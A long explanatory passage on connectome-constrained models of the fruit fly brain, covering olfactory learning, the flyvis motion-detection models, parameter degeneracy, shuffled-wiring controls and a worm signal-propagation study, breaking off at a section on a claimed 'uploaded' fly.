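The model differs most from a living fly in its sense of smell. Smell neurons of the same type send their axons to the same small cluster of synapses, called a glomerulus, in the antennal lobe. Projection neurons carry the signal from there to about 4,500 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, and these cells connect to the mushroom body output neurons (MBONs). In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells. Different odours activate different sets, so a fly can learn to avoid one odour without avoiding them all.

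In the BANC model, each of two test odours activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. Once a brief stimulus had started the activity, 67 per cent of the Kenyon cells kept firing without any olfactory input.

Minnick and colleagues traced this to 105 local neurons in the antennal lobe that release acetylcholine. These neurons excite projection neurons, which excite them in return, so the activity sustains itself. In living flies, much of the excitation from these cells passes through gap junctions, and inhibition dominates between glomeruli. The model instead treats each of their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation.

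A wrong transmitter prediction makes the problem worse. A neuron called APL inhibits Kenyon cells in living flies, but the software predicted that it releases acetylcholine, so in the model it excites them. Making APL inhibitory in the model lowered the active share from 68 to 42 per cent, which is still far too high.

The researchers therefore multiplied the output of the 105 local neurons by a constant between 0 and 1. They had decided in advance to use the largest tested value that left between 3 and 15 per cent of Kenyon cells active and kept the two odours reasonably distinct. That value was 0.15, which left 6 per cent of the cells active. Because the researchers chose the constant to match measurements from flies, the scaled network is not a pure test of the wiring.

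Asis found the same problem in FlyWire, so it is not specific to BANC. There, 44 excitatory local neurons made almost every odour activate the same projection neurons. Asis made these 44 neurons inhibitory, which solved the problem but left too few Kenyon cells active, so it then multiplied the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells by eight.

To add learning, Minnick and colleagues let some of the synapses from Kenyon cells to MBONs weaken when activity in both cells coincided with a punishment signal, which stood for dopamine. They trained 20 flies with odour and punishment together and 20 with punishment alone. Before training, every fly approached the odour. The number that still reached it afterwards was:

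| | Odour with punishment | Punishment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Local neurons scaled to 0.15 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In the original network, the Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses whether or not an odour was present. The fly avoided the odour afterwards but had not learned to associate it with punishment. In the scaled network, few Kenyon cells fired without an odour, so punishment alone changed little.

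This experiment used only one odour, so it shows that learning required an odour but not that it was specific to the trained odour. Minnick and colleagues tested specificity separately, without the body. In the scaled network, training on one odour reduced the MBONs' response to it by about a third. The response to an odour with no glomeruli in common fell by only 13 to 28 per cent as much, while the response to an odour that shared four of its five glomeruli fell almost as much. In the original network, the responses to the trained and untrained odours fell by the same amount however many glomeruli they shared. Scaling did not make every odour learnable. For one odour, all the MBON output came from a single cell that other neurons could drive without the Kenyon cells, and weakening the Kenyon cells' synapses had no effect on it.

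Asis also found fairly specific learning, using a different learning rule. After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the response of the approach MBONs to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. The balance of MBON activity changed only about an eighth as much for an unpaired odour as for the paired one. The strength of the learning depended on the constants Asis chose. Multiplying the connections to Kenyon cells by six instead of eight roughly halved the effect.

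The simulated flies' learned avoidance also depended on a rule outside the connectome. The rule calculated valence from the spikes of mushroom body output neurons (MBONs), subtracting those that signal avoidance from those that signal approach. When Minnick and colleagues instead added up the spikes of all MBONs, the valence could not become negative. After training with odour and punishment, 19 of 20 flies still walked to the odour, even though their synapses had weakened.

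## Fitting what the connectome leaves out

Minnick et al. and Asis adjusted a few constants by hand to repair the model fly's sense of smell. A program can search for hundreds of constants at once if it has a score to improve. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp et al. (2024) scored their network on detecting motion, which flies do all the time. They kept the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits fixed, fed film clips into the network, and used gradient descent to find the missing constants. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each constant would affect the error, shifts every constant slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

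The resulting models, known as flyvis, learned only from films and wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues could therefore use published recordings of neurons purely as a test.

### A repeating column

A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of some 700 to 900 units, each with its own lens. Behind each unit lies a column of neurons, and nearly the same cell types recur in every column. Lappalainen and colleagues relied on this regularity because their data covered only a small share of the neurons. From two partial maps with 1,801 neurons in total, they estimated how many synapses a neuron of one type typically makes onto a neuron of another type a given number of columns away. They then repeated this pattern across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Because it repeats one typical column, it leaves out the irregularities of any real fly's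 wiring.

Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike. They release more transmitter as their voltage rises, so the model uses a smooth equation instead of the integrate-and-fire rule. For neuron i, which belongs to type a, the equation is

τ_a · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_a + e_i + Σ_j w_ij · f(V_j)

Here V_i is the neuron's voltage, V_a is the resting voltage of its type, and τ_a is the type's time constant. The light input e_i reaches only the photoreceptors. The function f turns negative voltages into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A connection from neuron j, which belongs to type b, has the weight

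w_ij = σ_ab · α_ab · N_ij

where N_ij is the synapse count, σ_ab is the sign (+1 or −1) and α_ab is the strength of a single synapse. The counts come from the maps. The signs come mostly from data on which transmitter genes each cell type expresses, with guesses for a minority of types. Training changes neither.

Training sets the time constant and resting voltage of each cell type, and the synaptic strength for each pair of connected types. Five synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell always have half the weight of ten, but they may have more or less weight than five from a Tm3 cell. The untrained fly model gives every synapse in the brain the same strength.

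Sharing parameters in this way makes the search much smaller:

| Assumption (each row keeps those above it) | Parameters to learn |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| All columns have the same wiring | 3,046,355 |
| Connections span at most five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types in the connectome connect | 55,185 |
| Strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

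The steps in the last two rows use the connectome and together reduce the number of parameters about 500-fold. The 734 that remain are 604 synaptic strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. There are 65 of each, rather than 64, because the giant neuron CT1 has branches in two regions that work separately, and the model treats them as two cell types.

### Training on films

The task was to estimate *optic flow*, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true movement of every point is available. They converted each frame to grey and reduced it to 721 points, one per column. The network received 19 frames at a time, or about 0.8 seconds of film.

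A second, smaller network called the decoder then turned the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate of the flow. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant. Motion can't be estimated from one image, so the simulated fly circuit had to compare the present image with earlier ones. Training adjusted the circuit and the decoder together to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and the true flow.

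Gradient descent can reach different solutions, so Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. They ranked the models by their error on film clips kept out of training and focused on the ten best.

### Comparison with recorded neurons

The team compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. One test was whether the models could predict which cell types are ON and which are OFF. ON cells respond more strongly when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells when it gets darker. Experimenters had already established this preference for 32 of the modelled types, so guessing would be right for about 16. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30.

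The models were also tested on the direction of movement. T4 and T5 are the first cells in the fly's visual system that respond more to movement in one direction than in others. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes, labelled a to d, for the four main directions. As a group, the models reproduced these responses, and they correctly showed no direction preference in the nine cell types that send signals to T4 and T5.

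The models also detect motion in much the same way as the fly. A T4 cell receives fast excitation from one position in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position. When an edge moves in the cell's preferred direction, the excitation arrives before the inhibition and the cell responds, but when the edge moves the other way, the two overlap and largely cancel. In the models, most of this difference in response comes from the timing of inhibition from Mi4 cells. Excitation between T4 cells with the same preferred direction, which experimenters have paid less attention to, strengthens the response.

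The best group of models wrongly predicted that the voltage of Tm4 cells rises in response to a brief flash, when it falls. The models also suggested that five less-studied cell types, including TmY3, respond to moving bright edges. If that is right, TmY3 may belong to a second motion pathway, because it receives no input from cells already linked to motion.

The good results for direction hold only across the group of models. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of the released models has the correct direction selectivity for all eight T4 and T5 subtypes at once. The median can still be right for every subtype if different models are wrong on different ones. To get a single working model, the study took the one with the lowest error and replaced its T4d cell parameters with those of the second-best model.

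### Withholding parts of the connectome

Lappalainen and colleagues then tested how much of this accuracy came from training and how much from each kind of anatomical information. When they kept the full connectome but used random parameters and trained only the decoder, the models still predicted contrast preferences well but predicted direction selectivity and preferred direction poorly.

Other models were fully trained but given less of the connectome. Those given only a list of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly overall. Models given the signs of the connections predicted contrast preferences correctly. This makes sense because whether light excites or inhibits a cell depends largely on how many inhibitory steps lie between the photoreceptors and that cell. Predicting direction selectivity required the connections between individual cells. With these connections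 but no synapse counts, models could predict that T4 and T5 are direction-selective, but not which direction each subtype prefers.

How neurons are sorted into types also matters, because cells of the same type share parameters. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type and the four T5 subtypes into another did not make the models worse. But merging all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another made them perform about as badly as models with random parameters.

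### Equal scores, opposite directions

Even with the full connectome and full training, the 50 models disagreed about some cells. In a living fly, T4c cells prefer upward motion. The models fell into three groups:

| T4c cells in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups differ in error by less than 0.4 per cent, although their T4c cells do opposite things. This is an example of degeneracy, in which different parameters, and sometimes different mechanisms, produce nearly the same performance.

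The reversal comes from two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 cells from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell. The models with upward-preferring T4c cells reproduce this, but in those with downward-preferring T4c cells the two are swapped. In those models, a bright edge triggers the delayed inhibition on the opposite side of the T4 cell, reversing the cell's preferred direction. The task probably does little to penalise this mistake because the decoder is trained alongside the circuit and can learn to interpret T4c activity as downward motion.

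*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) concludes from this case that a task score alone does not identify a mechanism. The score is still informative, since models with lower error tended to have more realistic direction tuning (a correlation of 0.60). The correct T4c group also had the lowest error, but the margin was so small that a researcher who did not already know the answer could hardly rely on it. Later stress tests such as *FlyHack* (2026) examine how much other conclusions drawn from flyvis depend on which trained model is used.

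Recording T4c cells alone resolves the ambiguity. If they prefer upward motion, only the first group of models remains, and those models also have the correct contrast preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. A recording from one cell type therefore determines the contrast preferences of two others without recording them.

### One wiring, two behaviours

An invented circuit of two neurons shows how this works. A light of strength s drives neuron A. A excites B, and B inhibits A. Suppose we know the exact strength of both connections, and the only unknown is B's threshold θ, the amount of input it needs before it responds. Once the activity settles,

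A = s − B

B = 2A − θ, or zero if 2A is smaller than θ

With s at 6 and the wiring unchanged, A settles at 2 and B at 4 if θ is 0. If θ is 20, B stays silent and A settles at 6. If B also reacts more slowly than A, the two settings produce different responses to a light. When θ is 0, A jumps as the light comes on and then drops back as the inhibition builds, so it mainly signals the change. When θ is 20, A stays high for as long as the light is on.

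Recording A is enough to tell the two cases apart. If A settles at 2, the first equation gives B = 6 − 2 = 4, although nobody has recorded B, and the second gives θ = 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. Without the wiring, the same recording would reveal almost nothing about B. It would be consistent with a B that has an activity of 4 and a connection of this strength, a B that has an activity of 1 and a connection four times as strong, or no inhibition at all and an A that responds weakly to light.

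Even when the wiring is known, the recording may not determine θ. If A settles at 6, then B must be silent, but any threshold of 12 or more would explain that. Only a brighter light can distinguish these thresholds. With s at 15, a threshold of 12 gives A = 9 and B = 6, while a threshold of 30 gives A = 15 and B = 0. A model can therefore match every recording made so far and still fail on a new stimulus. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings of real brains are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters, and that experimenters also need to stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

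Some wiring diagrams rule out more of a circuit's possible behaviours than others. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained each of the 64 ways to connect three neurons on all 256 functions that turn three yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A few wirings learned many of the functions, but most learned almost none. In networks of three and four neurons, the capable wirings tended to contain short loops, in which two or three neurons connect back to one another. The circuit of A and B is such a loop. A wiring diagram with many loops is therefore compatible with more behaviours, which makes it harder to infer what the circuit does from the diagram alone.

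Lappalainen and colleagues found that the density of connections also matters. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated them as brains with a known connectome. They then trained new networks on the same task, keeping the connections and their signs but not their strengths. When the original contained 10 per cent of the possible connections, matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation was 0.38. Giving the new networks estimates of each connection's strength, wrong by up to half, raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, and synapse counts provide a rough estimate of relative strength, so flyvis had both advantages.

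Success on a task is weaker evidence when a model has many free parameters. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) kept the fly's connections but gave each one its own trainable weight, and trained the network on sums such as 38 + 45. Flies do not do arithmetic like this, so the network's ability to add is no evidence of how a fly's brain works. Flyvis is convincing as a model of the fly because its activity matches recordings of real neurons.

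### Predicting unrecorded neurons

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied in general how many neurons an experimenter would have to record. They simulated pairs of networks, each with a teacher and a student. The teacher stands for the brain, and the researchers know everything about it. The student has the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as their *bias* (which acts like a threshold) and their *gain* (how steeply their output rises with input). The researchers trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and then compared the activity of the rest. Unlike flyvis, the student does not have to perform a task.

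The connectome alone often does not determine the activity, because many combinations of bias and gain are possible and they can produce different dynamics. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes this as the main lesson of the theory, together with the finding that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's tests, student networks that had the connectome and were trained on a few recorded neurons predicted the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance, while those without the connectome did not.

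The number of recordings needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the network's activity, which is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the network's size. If the activity of a thousand neurons combines only five patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons may reveal how strong each pattern is at any moment. The wiring then helps determine what the other neurons are doing. The theory also estimates which neurons to record next to improve the predictions most.

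This is encouraging for large brains, where experimenters can record only a small share of neurons, but it does not mean that a few hundred recordings would be enough for a mouse. An animal's neural activity may have few dimensions while it watches a screen with its head held still, and many more while it forages or fights. The experiment was also easier than the real problem. The student had an error-free connectome, whereas real maps miss many synapses. The teacher and student were also the same kind of network, but nobody knows exactly which equations describe real neurons. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, from the larva's circuits for movement and the adult's circuits for sense of direction, but their activity was simulated.

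### Fitting wiring and whole-brain recordings together

The next step is to fit such models to recordings from living brains. Modellers did this first for the worm, whose nervous system is small enough to record in large part. In 2026, Li, Ping and colleagues released a preprint on the fly, *Connectome-constrained modeling identifies neurons and synapses that sustain spontaneous activity in Drosophila*, which has not been peer reviewed. According to *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues fitted a connectome-constrained model to brain-wide recordings and used it to identify the neurons and synapses that keep the brain active without a stimulus.

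The untrained fly models lack spontaneous activity, which is why the neuron DNa02 steered one of them the wrong way. A model fitted to recordings could supply realistically structured background activity, but whether that would correct the steering is an open question.

Some joint fits use coarser recordings. BrainTrace, a training method from 2026, takes a spiking model that uses FlyWire's connections and fits it to the resting activity of whole brain regions. As with fMRI, a good match at that scale gives little information about single neurons.

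In mouse models, the wiring is a looser constraint. Researchers have used the MICrONS data on nearly 12,000 neurons to set the starting weights and positions of units in recurrent networks. These networks outperformed unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks, but that does not show that their units behave like the neurons they represent.

Which neurons appear essential in a fitted model may depend on the criterion for a working circuit. Mahdavi and colleagues examined this in a simulation of the fly's walking circuits, which earlier work had reduced to 148 neurons that could still produce the walking rhythm. They kept 145 of these, the inputs and motor neurons, in every version, so only the other three were being tested. Removing any one of the three stopped the circuit from working. They found no alternative circuit as small when they allowed a score for the rhythm, on a scale from 0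 to 1, to fall by up to 0.05, but other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also qualified when they allowed a fall of 0.10. They stress that such findings describe a simulator and do not show what a living fly needs.

If an unrecorded neuron drives both neuron A and neuron B, their activity rises and falls together, and a model fitted to the recordings may wrongly include a strong connection from A to B. A connectome prevents this mistake when A has no connection to B, but not when the connection is weak. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the causal effect of one neuron on another that remains valid when unrecorded neurons influence both.

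Combining a connectome with recordings still allows experiments that neither allows alone. Neurons in a fitted connectome model act on one another, unlike those in the mouse's digital twin, so a researcher can silence one, see which others change, and repeat the experiment in an animal. However, recordings used for fitting can't also serve as an independent test, as all 26 studies did for flyvis. Modellers therefore have to set some recordings aside for testing, preferably ones with different stimuli or with silenced neurons.

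For the fly, the wiring and the recordings also come from different animals. Where wiring varies between individuals, as it does in the mushroom body, a fit may adjust a neuron's excitability to make up for connections in the map that the recorded fly lacked. Researchers are now mapping the brain of a zebrafish whose activity they recorded, which would avoid this problem because both datasets would come from the same animal.

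## Testing whether the measured wiring matters

A connectome model can perform well for reasons unrelated to its wiring, such as a lucky fit or a helpful rule outside the network. Modellers therefore compare it with a control version whose connections have been rewired. If the model with the measured wiring does better, they conclude that the brain's structure explains part of its function.

A recent example is the preprint *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. On sums left out of training, networks with the male fly's wiring gave the right answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent for rewired ones. In a second task, the networks had to match short descriptions to sequences of sensations in the fly's legs. The measured wiring scored 71 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the best of 20 rewired networks.

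The usual argument depends on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the shuffle changes only the feature in question, and the second is that the parameters a connectome does not supply work equally well with both wirings.

### What a shuffle keeps

The most common shuffle swaps the targets of two connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the swap connects A to D and C to B instead. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs, but after millions of swaps little else about the original wiring remains.

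In the addition study, only 0.6 per cent of the original connections survived. The share of connections with a partner running in the opposite direction fell from 30 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. In the language task, the shortest route from sensory neurons to output neurons fell from an average of 2.55 steps to 1.38. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the result shows only that something beyond the number of connections matters.

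Other shuffles keep more or less of the original, and so test different claims:

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What a drop in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Total numbers of neurons and connections | Some feature of the wiring matters, perhaps only that some neurons have more connections than others |
| Target swaps | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Something beyond those numbers matters |
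| Target swaps in the interior only | Also every connection that leaves a sensory neuron or reaches a motor one | The wiring in between matters |
| Target swaps between neighbours | Also the rough position of each neuron's partners | More matters than which cells lie close together |
| Shuffle within a cell type | The pattern of connections between types | Differences between individual cells matter |

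The choice of shuffling method can change the result. In the preprint *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated animals that foraged in a small two-dimensional world. Some had brains based on a compressed version of FlyWire, and others had shuffled versions of the same brain. After 550 generations, the animals with ordinary shuffled brains scored about 0.2 units higher in fitness than those with the unshuffled brain.

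The shuffled networks were ahead because shuffling had created a shortcut. In the compressed connectome, only 0.012 per cent of the smell neurons' output goes straight to the descending neurons that control movement. The ordinary shuffles raised this to almost 11 per cent, and a direct link from smell to movement helps in a simple foraging task. When Park shuffled only the interior, the average difference fell within 0.1 units, the margin set for treating two wirings as equivalent. Adding shortcuts to the connectome raised its fitness by 0.44 units. In a later experiment, rewiring the same sensory and motor connections without creating shortcuts had no detectable effect.

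The measured interior wiring was therefore no better than shuffled wiring at this task. Fitness averaged over the whole run, the main measure Park had registered in advance, also did not differ between the connectome and any control. But the task may not have needed what a fly's brain is good at, since Park detected no learning about particular odours in any group.

A model can also show no difference between measured and rewired connections because it is too simplified. In a nerve-cord simulation, Mahdavi and colleagues found that neurons depended on one another no more with the measured wiring than with rewired connections. Their model treated every connection as excitatory, which removes much of what distinguishes real circuits from one another.

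### Three ways to tune a control

Even with a suitable shuffle, the starting parameters can favour one wiring. Another preprint, *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026), compared flyvis with a random graph of the same size. When both started from parameters already trained on the connectome, the measured wiring had a lower error after five training steps (0.51 compared with 0.70). When both started from the same random parameters, the gap disappeared.

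Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, while the original flyvis models were trained for about 250,000 steps, so the result applies only to the very beginning of learning. A stricter control that preserved each neuron's number of connections also matched the connectome, but its 250,000 swaps could have changed at most a third of the connections.

In a preprint from November 2026, Liu distinguishes three ways of setting the unmeasured physiology:

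| Protocol | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred tuning | Tune the parameters until the measured wiring works, then give the same values to the control | Do parameters chosen for one wiring suit another? |
| Separate tuning | Find the best parameters for each wiring | Which wiring has the better best case? |
| Constrained tuning | Tune each wiring separately, but only within values that independent data allow | Which wiring does better with physiology the animal could have? |

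Liu describes transferred tuning, where rewired networks keep settings tuned for the real wiring, as current practice. In the navigation test by Minnick and colleagues, for example, the rewired networks used a synaptic weight chosen to make the real wiring work.

Tuning parameters on the measured wiring and reusing them on a control can favour the measured wiring even when wiring makes no difference. Suppose a researcher tries hundreds of parameter settings on the measured wiring and on a control that is equally good on average. A wiring's score at any one setting depends partly on how good the setting is for both wirings and partly on how well it happens to suit that one. If the researcher keeps only the settings at which the measured wiring scores above a threshold, those settings will tend to suit the measured wiring better than the control.

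If the scores follow a bell curve, the false advantage is

σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. λ is the number of standard deviations by which the average kept score exceeds the average of all scores, and it depends on how strict the threshold is. The measured wiring's kept scores average σλ above its overall average. The control's scores at the same settings average only ρσλ above its overall average, because the two wirings' scores are only partly correlated. The formula is the difference between these two amounts.

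If σ = 0.10, ρ = 0.5 and the researcher keeps the best half of the settings, λ is about 0.80. The measured wiring then scores 0.08 above its average and the control 0.04 above its own, so the measured wiring seems better by 0.04 although the two are equally good. If the researcher keeps only the best tenth, λ rises to about 1.75 and the false advantage to 0.09.

Researchers often select a model's settings using one measure and compare wirings using another. For example, they might keep the settings at which the model learns, then compare how much it remembers. This can bias the comparison towards either the real or the shuffled wiring. To measure the bias, Liu labelled one shuffled wiring "real" and compared it with other shuffles of the same kind, so any advantage for the labelled wiring must come from the procedure.

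All six kinds of shuffle produced a false advantage on average, although one was small enough to be due to chance. The false advantage was about 0.016 in a model of smell learning, where nearly half the settings passed the threshold. In a model of the fly's sense of direction, where only 10 to 14 per cent passed, it was 0.09 for one shuffle and 0.18 for another. Tuning each wiring separately has no such bias on average, because both wirings get the same search.

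### Dopamine, smell and heading

Liu's first model, of the mushroom body, learned 60 odours in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment. The score was the accuracy with which it remembered them at the end. Liu varied seven unmeasured quantities, including how fast synapses change, in 200 combinations. A second model, of the fly's compass, had six unmeasured quantities and 400 combinations. The table shows how far the measured wiring scored above the control:

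| Feature that the control scrambles | Transferred tuning | Separate tuning | Constrained tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Outputs of the Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Layout of the compass circuit | +0.72 | about +0.61 | no independent data |

In a fly, one group of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment, and the two groups mostly connect to different output neurons. Mixing up these connections impaired memory under every protocol.

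In the Kenyon-cell test, whether the measured wiring beats the control depends on which cells are active. The control gives each Kenyon cell the outgoing connections of another. Because this shuffle mixes outputs across cell types, the control's memory is about equally good whichever type is active. α′β′ cells, one of the three main types, make up 17.7 per cent of all Kenyon cells. The measured wiring's memory gets worse as their share of the active cells rises. It is better than the control's when that share is below about 15 per cent and worse when it is above about 22 per cent.

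Transferred and separate tuning both select settings where α′β′ cells make up a low share of the active cells, because the measured wiring performs best there. In living flies, however, α′β′ cells are reportedly the most excitable type, so their share should be above 17.7 per cent. When constrained tuning enforces that minimum, the measured wiring performs worse than the shuffled wiring. Liu wrote down four predictions before repeating the test with new settings and new shuffles, and all four held. But in the repeat, the model learned well at only 11 settings above the minimum.

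Shuffling outputs only among cells of the same type made almost no difference. The result therefore concerns how the types are wired, and gives little information about the wiring of individual cells.

Imaging data that Liu cites allow a more precise estimate. A typical odour activates about 30 per cent of α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of αβ cells and 7 per cent of γ cells. With FlyWire's cell counts, the α′β′ share of active cells is

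(0.30 × 917) / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) ≈ 0.44

At shares around this value, the model with the measured wiring learned adequately at 1 of 120 settings, and its memory accuracy was 51 per cent, close to chance. The shuffled version learned at 34 per cent of settings. Real flies learn odours with roughly this wiring and this mix of cells, so the model is probably at fault. Liu suggests it may lack inhibition that acts differently on each cell type. The same failure limits the dopamine result, which Liu did not test at a share of 44 per cent.

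The fly's compass is a ring of neurons in which a single bump of activity marks the direction the fly is facing, even in the dark. In Liu's model of 155 neurons, the measured wiring held a bump at 42 per cent of the settings, and fully rewired circuits never did. Circuits with only one part shuffled held it at 5 or 10 per cent. The circuit's layout therefore makes a stable bump much easier to obtain. But Liu notes that another study trained a separate gain for every neuron and got shuffled compass wiring to hold a heading, though not on a ring.

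### The mirrored connectome

For flyvis, Liu built a control in which every connection keeps its synapse count but runs the same distance in the opposite direction across the grid of columns. With the same parameters, this mirrored network processes a film as the original would process that film turned by 180 degrees, so it should be able to estimate motion almost as well if its decoder reverses the directions. A second control scrambles synapse counts among positions, which destroys the spatial pattern of inputs that each cell relies on.

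The table gives each network's median error on the motion task, where lower is better and a network that always reports no motion scores 5.77:

| Wiring | Transferred parameters | After 2,000 retraining steps | After 20,000 retraining steps | Known to be achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Scrambled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | unknown |

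With transferred parameters, the mirrored wiring did worse than the scrambled wiring in all 50 published models, even though a nearly perfect solution exists for the mirrored wiring. Retraining reduced the gap, but the mirrored wiring still did worse. Its good solution requires a very different decoder, and retraining started from the old one. In one model that Liu retrained for 100,000 steps, which wiring did better depended on which saved version was scored.

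Liu did not train the controls from random parameters to completion. These results show that the comparison is unfair, but they do not establish whether the measured wiring has an advantage in flyvis. The models that Lappalainen and colleagues trained with parts of the connectome withheld are better evidence that it does.

### Conclusions that depend on the trained model

Another kind of control is a model that doesn't use the connectome. The October 2026 preprint *FlyHack* compared the 50 flyvis models with convolutional networks trained on the same motion task. When a pattern swaps light and dark as it moves, flies see it moving backwards. Both kinds of network showed the same reversal at some speeds. Flies also turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and shade, and neither kind of network reproduced this.

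Flyvis was more robust to small, deliberately misleading changes to the image than a convolutional network with the same number of parameters, but larger convolutional networks were nearly as robust. A fly-like response is therefore weak evidence that the wiring matters, since networks without that wiring can produce it. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of wiring, because the two designs differ in their feedback connections, time constants and training as well.

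The flyvis models also differ in which cells they depend on. When the output of the T4 and T5 cells was silenced, 40 of the 50 models reproduced their normal response to at most two of eight test clips, but two models still did so for six. The decoder reads these cells directly, so part of the damage may come from removing its input. A search for a small set of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of T4 and T5 succeeded in 25 of the 50 models.

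Each model in the ensemble has eight T4 and T5 subtypes, for a total of 400. Only 190 of these had a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the one found in flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. A researcher who picked a different trained model could reach a different conclusion about the same circuit.

Which connections rank as most important also depends on how an experimenter "removes" them. The experimenter can set a connection's signal to zero, replace it with an average, or substitute the signal recorded during another stimulus. In the ten models tested, only about six of the 20 most important connections were the same under all three methods.

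### Signals in a living worm

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed study, directly tested whether signals in an animal follow its wiring, which comparisons between models cannot show. The researchers used light to activate single neurons in the heads of 113 immobilised worms while recording calcium signals from other neurons. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those possible. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Many pairs joined by a synapse or gap junction reliably showed no response.

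The team then simulated the same experiment using connection strengths from the connectome, signs predicted from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. Neuron pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the worm, so the wiring is informative. Overall agreement was still poor, with an R² below 0, which means the simulation did worse than predicting the average response every time. The match improved but remained poor when the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding connections.

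Part of the explanation is that neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Mutant worms with impaired neuropeptide release had fewer responding pairs of neurons, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Simulations based on the connectome alone, such as those in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, leave these signals out.

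The experiment was limited because the genetically modified worms moved much less than normal ones and the strict statistical test missed many real responses. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. Neuropeptides might matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, where they have further to diffuse. Even so, the worm results show that a model could do better than its shuffled control and still predict the animal's responses badly.

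### Conditions for a claim about wiring

Liu's recommendations and the other studies suggest that a claim about wiring should meet these conditions:

- The shuffle breaks the feature that the claim is about and as little else as possible. Researchers report side effects such as new short cuts from the senses to the muscles.
- Each wiring gets its own tuning, with the same effort and a starting point that favours neither.
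- The parameters stay within measured limits where these exist, and the model with the real wiring still performs the task there. If it fails, the comparison reveals a fault in the model and cannot show which wiring is better.
- The advantage holds across many parameter settings and trained models, and it is larger than the one that appears when researchers label a shuffled wiring "real".
- For a claim about the animal, experimenters stimulate or silence the same neurons in the animal and find the effects that the model predicts.

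## Simulated fly bodies and the claim of an uploaded fly

In early March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats, while dots representing its neurons light up beside it. A few days later, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. "Upload" usually means an emulation of one particular individual, so Andregg was claiming much more than the builders of the underlying models had.

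### The loop from sugar to footstep

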